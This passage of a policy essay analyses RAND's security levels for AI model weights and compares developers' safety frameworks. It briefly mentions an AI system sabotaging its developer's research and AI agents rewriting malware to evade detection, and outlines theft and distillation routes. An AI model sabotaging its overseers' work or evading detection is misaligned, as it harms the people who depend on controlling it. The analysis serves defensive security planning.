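The estimates of feasibility and time date from 2024. In its report's summary, RAND (2024) listed eight urgent measures and judged that frontier developers could achieve most of them within about a year if they prioritised them. The measures were to plan against the theft of weights, centralise the copies, give fewer people access, harden the interfaces, set up insider threat programmes, build several layers of defence, hire advanced outside red teams and adopt confidential computing, which RAND described as harder than the others. No frontier developer was yet carrying out all eight comprehensively.

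RAND did not estimate how long each level would take to reach. But apart from confidential computing, the priorities come largely from the lists for SL2 and SL3, and none of these priorities requires a new invention or government help. This suggests that a determined company could get most of the way to SL3 on its own. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, and differed only on details for SL3. Many thought that plenty of organisations already had many of the lower-level measures in place.

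SL4 depends more on other companies. Even a developer with a hundred security specialists needs chip makers to supply hardware that passes an audit and supports confidential computing, and probably needs a cloud provider to offer a special service. RAND expected confidential computing to become feasible for this purpose in the near term.

RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to carry out all the measures. The main obstacle was the need to serve customers, because nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. RAND gave five years as an illustration, not a forecast, of how long it might take to develop and deploy the missing measures, and doubted whether anyone would do the work without outside encouragement. In *A Sprint Toward Security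 Level 5*, Nevo argued for such encouragement, proposing a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

RAND says it left out solutions that require novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. This is plausible for guards, inspections and isolated networks, but less plausible for the new security modules, because nobody had built one and RAND listed many open questions about how they would work.

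RAND did not estimate what any level would cost, but it expected cost and effort to rise significantly from one level to the next. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those the experts expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND recommends that developers complete one level properly before they invest in the next. A company that has to move up several levels within a few years should start early on the measures that take longest.

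### Meeting the goal and completing the list

A developer can complete every item in a benchmark and still miss the security goal. For example, its security team might certify an SL3 function as hard to misuse but overlook a way to extract the weights one at a time. The developer would have completed that item, but a criminal gang could still steal the model.

A company may also meet a level's goal without implementing every measure on its list. Many experts considered the decoys at SL3 ineffective, so a company that leaves them out may be just as able to stop a criminal gang. RAND accepts that the best measures for a particular organisation may differ from the benchmark. This flexibility is sensible, but it also lets a company claim to meet a goal without implementing the listed measures. Some developers have adopted only the goals in their safety frameworks, which leaves outsiders with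 no agreed set of measures to check their claims against.

RAND sees the benchmarks as a way to tell whether a developer consistently falls short of what experts expect at a level. They are better suited to this than to proving that a developer has reached the level. A developer that lacks most of the SL3 measures, and has nothing comparable in their place, is very unlikely to stop OC3 attackers. Even a developer with all of them has met only the experts' estimate of the minimum, and at SL4 and SL5 the experts disagreed about what would be enough.

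RAND is cautious about how far anyone should rely on the lists. It rules out their use as a standard, provides them "for informational purposes only" and expects them to need corrections. It calls the benchmarks preliminary systems that "roughly achieve" each level. RAND is more confident in the report's conclusion, where it writes that organisations can use the levels and benchmarks to "concretely assess whether they roughly meet the threshold of a security level". In its 2026 follow-up, RAND called its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", whereas it had placed the 2024 benchmarks closer to the prescriptive end.

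The 2024 benchmarks refer to established security rules. At SL3, the developer follows NIST's requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. At SL4, it adopts controls equivalent to the strictest US government rules for cloud services, and at SL5, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. The benchmarks require only the measures, not the certificate or accreditation that goes with them, so a company could follow all these rules without any outside body confirming it.

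Some items on the lists would be easy for an assessor to check, such as a two-day deadline for critical updates. Others require judgement, such as whether a software supplier is "extremely reliable" or whether the company has invested significantly in advanced security systems. At least one is impossible to meet as written, because it requires the enclosure of the SL5 security module to reach Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware and software that has only four levels. More detailed work has followed, including *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), a first attempt to turn the top level into a standard for AI data centres.

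## What the levels leave out, and how AI-assisted attackers shift them

A developer that meets the goal for SL4 or SL5 has protected the secrecy of its weights, which is only part of AI security. RAND limited its 2024 report to the theft, copying or imitation of weights, but acknowledged that developers also need to keep training data and source code secret, prevent sabotage, stop customers from misusing their models and prepare for the aftermath of a theft. Some of the measures RAND lists help with these problems, but a company's level doesn't measure how well it handles them.

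A saboteur who alters the weights or slips harmful examples into the training data doesn't have to take anything out, so the output limits that are important from SL3 upwards are no obstacle. Checks for tampering are more useful. SL3 includes them for security software, and RAND points out that a developer could extend them to the rest of the system, but no level requires this. RAND also left training data poisoning off its list of attack vectors because it is less likely to be part of a theft.

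Criminals can also misuse a model without access to its weights, so better protection of the weights would not stop them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted, describes a case in which criminals stole a key to an AI service. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

### Copying a model through its answers

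The scale only partly covers distillation. In distillation, a company asks a strong model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which then picks up many of the original's abilities. The company never obtains the original weights, but RAND included distillation among its 38 attack vectors. From SL3 up, the developer looks for suspicious patterns in each customer's questions over time, and across all customers in case someone has spread the work over many fake accounts. It blocks questions that look like distillation, suspends accounts in severe cases, and limits how fast each account can use the model.

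RAND considers these AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other measures. For example, it expects that even a speed limit of 100 tokens per second would stretch the theft of a full set of weights over months, but one account could still collect 8.6 million tokens a day at that rate, or about 6.5 million words. That is tiny compared with terabytes of weights, but it is a lot of text to train on, and someone distilling the model can open more accounts.

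A developer cannot completely prevent distillation while it sells access to the model. Even the security module that RAND envisages for SL5, which would never release the weights, would have to return outputs to customers. Distillation takes more work than theft, though, because the copier has to train a model instead of running a stolen one.

Townsend (September 2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned that AI companies based in China were using distillation against leading American models.

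Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee in June that distillation matters for security because it transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. A rival state's hackers can then use the new model, and if its developer releases it openly, so can everyone else. RAND's levels don't apply to openly released models, so they don't help at that point. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The security argument holds even though these companies also have a commercial interest in stopping cheap imitations.

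### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep its weights safe and still lose its lead. Suppose it protects its weights at SL4 but its research only against opportunistic hackers, a combination Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider reasonable for a company that thinks its weights are the more likely target. Its researchers then discover how to train an equally good model with a third of the computing power. At a conference, one of them explains the method to a friendly stranger who works for a rival, and the rival uses it for its next model and later ones. The company still meets SL4, but it has given away roughly a year of progress, since better methods cut the computing power that language models needed for a given performance by about two-thirds a year between 2012 and 2023.

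How much a stolen idea is worth depends on the thief. A criminal gang could use stolen weights immediately, but it would need chips, data and engineers to use a stolen idea. It could still sell the idea to someone who has them. For a rival developer or a state with its own AI industry, a good training method may be worth more than any single model.

RAND's extension of the scale, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, covers these "algorithmic insights". They define them as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. Six are new:

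- drawing secrets out of people in conversation;
- former employees;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- surveillance from outside the premises;
- surveillance from inside them;
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

The report counts the other 38 as carried over from the 2024 list, but eight of them, including seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants, had no separate entry there.

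Most defences that work for weights depend on the weights being large and on few people needing a full copy. Neither condition holds for an idea that fits into a few sentences. An output limit of one gigabyte a month seriously hinders the theft of a terabyte of weights but does nothing to prevent the theft of ten lines of code. SL2 requires developers to keep weights off laptops, but they can't do the same with ideas, because researchers need to know them and use them in code, documents and messages.

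Weak attackers therefore have a better chance. The experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, which means getting information from people and includes what employees accidentally reveal in casual conversation.

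The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker. They build on the measures that protect weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. The main new defence is to divide secrets into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people.

| Level | How the company separates its secrets | Examples of other new measures |
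| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | No special separation | Private AI systems for internal tests; intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it | Exit procedures for departing staff; no sensitive ideas over insecure channels |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code words and their own confidentiality agreements | No personal devices for AI research; software that flags unusual behaviour by staff |
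| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; few or no shared systems | Rooms shielded against radio eavesdropping; strict travel rules; false information planted to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, and compartments use separate suppliers | No remote work on the secrets; living quarters on site; government-style clearance |

At ISL4, an employee planted by a foreign state should be able to reach only one compartment. This restriction greatly reduces productivity, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when protecting ideas than when protecting weights.

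Unlike the payment card standard, the insight levels also let each company choose what to protect. This makes them harder to compare across companies than the weight levels. One company could claim ISL3 for a handful of training methods, and another for all its research.

### The same controls against a stronger attacker

Even for weights, a company's security level can fall without any change in its defences if AI lets weak attackers do what only strong ones could do before.

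AI could make the levels' deadlines for security updates too long. When a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who has not installed the update. At SL2, a developer has 21 days to update its production systems. If a lone professional hacker, the kind of attacker SL2 is meant to stop, needs 30 days to turn an update into a working attack, the developer has at least nine days to spare. If AI cuts that work to three days, the hacker could have up to 18 days to break in, even though the developer meets the deadline. Even the seven-day deadline for critical updates at SL3 would leave a gap of up to four days.

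The hacker's times are invented, and RAND noted in 2024 that attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of a fix. Updates are also only one of many SL2 measures, so a developer with this gap would not automatically drop to SL1. But the same reasoning applies to any control that works by requiring more time or skill from the attacker.

RAND put the market price of a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's developer, at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Even the cheapest would use up the whole budget of an OC2 operation, unless the attacker has an AI system that can find one for less. RAND also explained that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against one with two, because many zero-days together can defeat monitoring software and a modest number of defensive layers. A criminal gang with dozens of zero-days could get through the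 two independent layers at SL3.

AI affects other controls less. It doesn't increase the amount of data a slow cable can carry or get anyone past an armed guard. It also doesn't give a lone hacker a state's legal powers or its access to communication networks. Someone with good AI tools might therefore match an intelligence agency at writing attack software but remain an amateur at everything else, which would make them hard to place on RAND's single scale.

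### What attackers and defenders did with AI in 2026

The best detailed evidence comes from an AI developer. Anthropic disrupted the operations in its September report between December 2025 and August 2026. It concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Several of its cases involved people it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it:

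- One operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.
- Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.
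- In another break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

States also benefit from AI assistance. Anthropic linked one operation, which targeted more than 20 organisations, to Russian espionage. The operation's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. This makes the ordinary antivirus products that RAND includes from SL1 less effective.

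The cases are better evidence that AI makes attacks faster and larger than that it gives weak attackers the abilities of states. Amateurs could already search for exposed passwords, and AI mainly let one person do it on a huge scale. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and it could not observe how the same people would have done without AI. None of the break-ins described here was an attempt to steal a frontier model from a developer with SL3 defences. Still, a lone operator who can search 1.8 million apps doesn't fit RAND's description of one person working for a few weeks. Anthropic also found that investigators can no longer reliably infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication, which makes it harder for a developer to know which class of attacker it is facing.

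Attacks on better-defended targets may be more relevant to the upper levels. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story from 5 December 2026, relayed a New York Times report. According to US officials, hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into the systems of several US government agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Artex can automate attacks on many organisations in quick succession. Reuters could not verify the report, and the story doesn't make clear whether the hackers would have failed without AI.

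Defenders can use the same abilities. In a 2024 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, an AI system found and fixed a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In 2025, Berkeley researchers used AI models to find 15 zero-days in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep system found about 20. Meserole cited these results as part of a steady trend, and argued that AI can also help defenders write and test fixes, sort through security alerts and replace old code with safer code. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme give trusted defenders access to advanced cyber capabilities.

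Finding a flaw first helps only if the fix reaches users in time. Each published fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw, so a company that still takes 21 days to install updates could be worse off when AI finds more flaws. A company that uses AI to test and install updates within hours could be better off. Frontier developers are well placed to do this, since they have the strongest models and large technical teams. Meserole was more worried about water companies, hospitals and local governments with few resources. But some of a developer's suppliers may also have few resources, which would make the SL3 rules for suppliers harder to meet.

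### Whether a scale tied to attackers ages well

The goals of RAND's scale should stay useful longer than any fixed list of measures. In 2030, legislators will still want developers to stop criminal gangs, whatever tools the gangs have by then. A company that follows a list from 2024 can remain compliant while its protection weakens. RAND also warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from what an organisation needs.

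Encryption shows how quickly a list of security measures could go out of date. RAND asks for at least 128-bit encryption of the weights at SL1 and 256-bit at SL2, and expected only a few capable states to be able to break the basic methods. In December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. If a discovery broke an encryption method that developers use, a company could keep using it and still meet the listed requirement, whereas a company that had promised to stop a class of attacker would have to replace it.

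A fixed list of requirements stays useful for comparing companies longer than a standard based on which attackers a company can stop. An assessor can check a 21-day deadline the same way in 2026 as in 2024 and compare the results. Whether a company can still stop a criminal gang depends on what gangs can do now, which changes quickly and is partly secret, so a company could stop meeting its level without anyone noticing.

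RAND's definitions don't specify whether the lone hacker in OC2 may spend the $10,000 budget on a team of AI agents. If so, SL2 gets harder to reach as the agents improve. If not, SL2 stays where it was in 2024, but a lone hacker with agents may now belong to a higher class, and a company at SL2 can't claim to stop them.

RAND's scale combines security goals with lists of measures, so regular revision could give it the advantages of both. RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences, in particular, to change rapidly. Without such revisions, companies' claims to have reached SL3 can be compared only if each claim gives a date and describes the AI tools the attacker is assumed to have.

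## How developers' safety frameworks use the levels

Developers use the security levels by attaching them to capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Google, for example, recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research. Such recommendations would work as a common standard only if other companies attached the same level to the same capability and at least some of them made a binding commitment to reach it.

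### The current frameworks side by side

In December 2025, METR quoted the passages on weight security from eleven safety frameworks. Only those from Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, mentioned RAND. Anthropic's passage did not, although the company had referred to RAND in 2023 and did so again in 2026.

The table below draws on Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For the other developers, it draws on METR's collection and on a critique by AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices.

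| Developer | Version and date | Names RAND? | Level or equivalent | Capability that triggers it | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | SL2+ (SL2 with additions by Google) | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation that could add severe harm | A recommendation to the whole field; Google may judge other security adequate |
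| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | SL3 | AI use that substantially speeds up AI progress | The same |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | SL4 | Ability to do the work of any Google team that improves AI | The same, and the whole field must take it on |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | No | Its own ASL-3 protections | Significant help for people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Details may change, but Anthropic promises equal or stronger protection |
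| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Yes | Roughly SL4 | Ability to replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons; automated or dramatically faster research | A recommendation to the industry, not a commitment |
| OpenAI | Version 2, as of December 2025 | Not in METR's excerpts | Practices for "High" models; those for "Critical" models still to come | High or critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
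| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | Not in METR's excerpts | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats; more at critical risk | High or critical risk in weapons, cyber operations or autonomy | Critical-level practices need more work and investment |
| xAI | As of December 2025 | Not in METR's excerpts | Protection against a motivated non-state actor | None; xAI describes this as already in place | None in the excerpts |
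| Meta | As of December 2025 | Not in METR's excerpts | Access for a core team only, or for a few experts | High or critical risk in cybersecurity, chemistry or biology | At critical risk, only what is feasible and commercially practicable |
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | Not in METR's excerpts | A list of controls | Critical ability in weapons, cyber operations or automated AI research | None in the excerpts |
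| Magic | As of December 2025 | Yes | Measures based on RAND's recommendations, without a level | Proficiency in cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication or possibly biological weapons | Applies once Magic sees evidence of the ability |
| G42 | As of December 2025 | Not in METR's excerpts | Its own security levels 1 to 4 | Rising ability in biology and cyberattacks | None in the excerpts |

Microsoft's goal for high-risk models is close to RAND's goal for SL3, though Microsoft doesn't use that term. xAI also names an attacker, a motivated non-state actor, but its definition excludes most of the insiders that RAND includes in the same class. A reader who knows RAND's scale can roughly place both companies on it.

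Amazon's and Meta's frameworks are harder to match to RAND's levels. Amazon lists controls it already uses. Its engineers log in with hardware tokens, which RAND asks for at SL2, and its servers offer confidential computing, which RAND asks for at SL4. Amazon doesn't specify which attackers these controls should stop, so the list doesn't correspond to a single level. Meta limits the number of people with access. At critical risk, it adds protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition a company could meet with almost any level of security.

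G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, is the most confusing case because it uses RAND's terms with different meanings. At G42's "security level 2", even a state-sponsored organisation should be highly unlikely to get the weights, whereas RAND's SL2 stops only opportunistic professionals. G42's levels 3 and 4 are both meant to resist concerted attempts with state support, so it is unclear what the top level adds.

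### Google's "generally aligned" levels

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, the same month as RAND's report, and has revised it three times. By mid-2025 the framework recommended a RAND level for each of several capability thresholds. These recommendations, quoted by AI Lab Watch, ranged from security "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2" to security generally aligned with SL4.

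Google explained in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that by "generally aligned" it meant aligned with RAND's goals and principles, not with RAND's benchmarks, which are lists of concrete measures. Google supported this by quoting RAND's disclaimer about the benchmarks, and it kept the explanation in version 3.1.

Google's choice is a fair reading of RAND, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. RAND's goal for SL3 is a system that can "likely" stop a criminal gang, and Google's level is "generally" aligned with that goal. Even a successful theft wouldn't prove that Google had fallen short, because a system that stops most gangs may still fail to stop one. Magic instead promised measures based on RAND's recommendations without committing to a level.

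Google says, for example, that SL3 may add ways to prevent one person from accessing the weights alone, and that SL4 may add isolation of the weights and better data centre security. It expects the actual measures to change substantially as research advances.

The main security change in version 3.1 is that Google now recommends "Security Level 2+", rather than SL2, for models that could help people do severe harm with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It defines this level as SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples of these measures include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks, checks of the training data for tampering, and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries.

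Google DeepMind's SL2+ falls between SL2 and SL3, where RAND's scale has no level. It is aimed at the attackers SL3 should stop, insiders and well-resourced criminals, but does not promise as much protection against them as SL3. Frontier Risk's commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new level an improvement, but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

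Google gives reasons for choosing security below SL3. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons have few or moderate resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it as an OC3 group could. This argument leaves out the possibility that a capable gang could steal the model and sell it to them. For models that help with cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the weights. But it expects defenders to use AI too and society to adapt, so it considers the harm to innovation from higher security unwarranted.

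Version 3.1 also extends the purpose of the levels. In 2025 Google wanted its security measures to prevent the theft of weights, and in 2026 it also wanted them to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights. RAND's levels don't measure protection against such changes. Google acknowledged in 2025 that RAND had not designed its scale for models that speed up AI research, but Google uses the scale for those models because it considers it the most useful reference available.

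These levels are all recommendations to the field. Google can proceed with a model that has crossed a threshold if it applies the recommended level or otherwise judges its security adequate. One reason it can give for that judgement is that other developers protect similar models no better. Google also says its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels.

### Anthropic's two scales

In 2023, before the levels were public, Anthropic said that its security standard drew on RAND's forthcoming report. It already had its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which cover misuse by customers as well as security. In October 2024 it replaced the detailed measures required for ASL-3 with a description of the result they should achieve.

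By 2025, the ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". According to METR's excerpts, the standard covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, internal employees, and broad state programmes that did not specifically target Anthropic. To show compliance, Anthropic had to model the threats, follow established security frameworks, plan audits and independent tests, and account for copies of its models at other companies.

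ASL-3 and SL3 cover different attackers despite sharing a number. ASL-3 includes some state operations, which RAND leaves for SL4, and excludes some insiders, whom RAND puts in SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 covers. ASL-3 had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. AI Lab Watch quotes the new exception, which covers people who can request access to systems that process the weights.

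Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses didn't require protection against these insiders. For weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk. For automated research, it mainly worried that the AI itself might sabotage the company's work.

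AI Lab Watch calls the exception dubious because it probably covers many people, and an outsider who hacks any one of them can use that person's access. Anthropic's explanation addresses how many employees might steal the weights but doesn't answer this objection. AI Lab Watch also notes that Anthropic added the exception at the last minute, presumably because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. The timing fits this suspicion, but Anthropic's stated reasons could also be sincere.

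Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, refers to RAND again. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current text, version 3.4, mentions SL4 only in the recommendations for the industry. For ordinary chemical and biological threats, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic uses its own scale to describe its current protection and RAND's to describe the protection the industry will need. It has stopped writing lists of controls for future levels, which it found too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about its security and which attackers that argument should cover.

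Anthropic expects that a developer with highly automated research would "likely" need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The exact need depends on the strongest attackers not bound by credible industry-wide safety rules, because those who are bound need not count as threats to one another's weights. The level needed could therefore fall if more of the strongest attackers accepted common rules, although RAND defines SL4 itself by a fixed class of attacker.

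SL4 also does not match Anthropic's goal. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backs the thieves, but SL4 is not meant to stop a leading state that makes the theft a top priority.

### Automated research: one capability, different levels

Google and Anthropic can be compared fairly directly on automated AI research, because both give a RAND level for it. If a company's models doubled the pace of AI progress but the company still needed its researchers, Google would probably regard this as a substantial acceleration. For that it recommends SL3, which protects against criminal gangs and insiders. A doubling is also Anthropic's test for "dramatic acceleration", for which it recommends roughly SL4, which protects against most state operations.

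Google says its level is lower because it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into the company's workflows. Someone who stole only the weights would gain less, so Google thinks this threshold doesn't justify the most costly security. Anthropic is more concerned that faster AI research would bring every other danger sooner. The companies disagree partly about how much of a research system's value is in its weights, and neither has publicly settled that question.

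Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two normal years of progress in one. In its example, a company's computing power normally triples each year, as does its efficiency in using that power, for a ninefold gain. At twice the normal pace, the company would make two years' gains in one, an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase. AI must also be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up, and further acceleration must seem likely. Google gives no figure for "substantially".

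Anthropic and Google both recommend SL4 for full automation of AI research, but they would reach that threshold at different times. Anthropic's threshold is a model that can replace its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times what they cost. Google's is a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly comparable cost. A model that did the work at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's cost limit but probably not Google's.

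The other frameworks differ more. According to AI Lab Watch's quotation, OpenAI's threshold for critical self-improvement is either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A doubled pace alone would fall well short of that threshold, and OpenAI had not defined its critical safeguards. Microsoft includes AI research under autonomy, and its protection for high-risk models resembles SL3. Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, so faster AI research would not trigger any of its requirements.

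Even a single company may struggle to tell whether it has crossed its threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below its threshold of a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Because the estimate is uncertain and close to the threshold, a small change in method could decide whether a company should be at SL4.

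On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what its existing models had shown. Under the 2023–2025 versions of its policy, such a conclusion could have obliged the company to strengthen its security before going further. Under version 3.4, the conclusion means that the SL4 recommendation applies, but it does not commit Anthropic to SL4.

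At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. These measures could be valuable steps towards SL4, but an outsider can't infer a security level from them.

### Why the highest levels depend on rivals

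Google and Anthropic make their highest levels depend on what other developers do because of a collective-action problem. Strong security slows research. If SL4 slowed a company down by 25% while its rivals stayed at SL2, the company would lose a three-month lead within a year. A thief could then steal a similar model from one of the rivals, so the company's extra security might not make the world much safer. Every developer could therefore prefer that all of them adopt SL4 and still refuse to go first.

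The slowdown is hypothetical, but both companies reason along these lines. Google thinks its recommended levels would have limited value to society unless the whole field applied them. Anthropic worries that if careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote in 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

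The 2025 wording of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by AI Lab Watch, already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic nevertheless describes its earlier policy as a commitment to acceptable risk regardless of what other developers did. In 2026, version 3 made this exception the starting point. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't implement the required safeguards, but did not lower any existing safeguards.

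OpenAI's exception is narrower in some ways. The company can adjust its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection, and only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic made commitments for situations in which the collective-action argument is weaker. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. It makes no firm promise to delay when a few companies are close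 in capability and some of them are careless.

A conditional promise only works if companies can tell whether the condition holds, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do so. AI Lab Watch adds that a company can't easily demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. A shared name for SL4 makes a conditional agreement easier to write but doesn't give companies a way to check compliance. A technical standard with a reliable test would let each company confirm that the others had reached SL4 before bearing the cost itself.

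A developer also gains more from its own security than the argument implies. AI Lab Watch points out that if a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up research, the original developer loses its lead and can't spend much time on safety without falling behind. Good security therefore protects the company's position as well as the public, which gives a leading developer some reason to act alone. The benefit is smaller for a company whose rivals already have equally good models.

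In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would unilaterally delay training its next model. According to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei considered the delay very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that he might extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

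The delay is evidence that a developer can sometimes make a sacrifice on its own despite competition. However, Amodei described the aim as a "higher standard of alignment and security" than Anthropic had at the time. Other developers can't tell from that description which attackers Anthropic wants to stop, so they wouldn't know what standard to match.

### Whether the plans are credible

AI Lab Watch reviewed the frameworks as they stood in mid-2025 and concluded that their stated security goals were too low. The companies planned for SL3 or SL4 at most, but AI Lab Watch thought that most of the benefit of security for powerful AI required SL5. It also doubted that the companies would follow their plans, because every framework allowed for changes and a company might not have the required security ready when its model crossed a threshold.

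Its objections to individual companies were mostly about missing detail:

- OpenAI's practices for high-risk models were so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether the company met them. They sounded to AI Lab Watch like SL2 or slightly better.
- Google gave no details that would make its plans credible, had no mechanism for accountability, and repeatedly called the levels recommendations.
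- Anthropic promised that a future ASL-4 standard would stop theft by state-level adversaries, but without a plan this amounted to asking for trust.

Later events partly support the criticism. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its promised ASL-4 standard, which it had not yet specified, with a recommendation to the industry. Google instead raised SL2 to SL2+ and added examples of measures, but it kept the exceptions. Neither change shows how secure the companies are, and a developer may protect its weights better than its framework requires.

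The developers' best defence for not committing to SL5 is that nobody knows how to build it, and it would be odd to criticise them for not making a promise they can't keep. RAND itself judged SL5 impossible in 2024. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic cited that judgement when it announced version 3 of its safety framework.

AI Lab Watch proposes, though, that companies prepare now to switch to SL5 quickly when they need it, rather than operate at SL5 immediately. They would start with the work that AI is unlikely to speed up. It accepts that SL5 would slow development and that companies need to coordinate. Based on conversations with security specialists, it estimates that preparing in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. If that is right, a company that waits until its models cross a threshold will be too late, and a six-week delay can help only a little.

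AI Lab Watch also wanted companies to state what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors, and to acknowledge when they fall short of it. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework comes close to this, though it recommends SL4 where AI Lab Watch expected SL5. Anthropic has committed to discussing in its risk reports which thresholds it has crossed and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended protections. It publishes a report every three to six months, so the one after August 2026 is due by February 2027. Anthropic has declared that it has met the threshold for automated research, so it should have to explain in that report how its security compares with SL4.

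## How laws, codes and policy proposals use the levels

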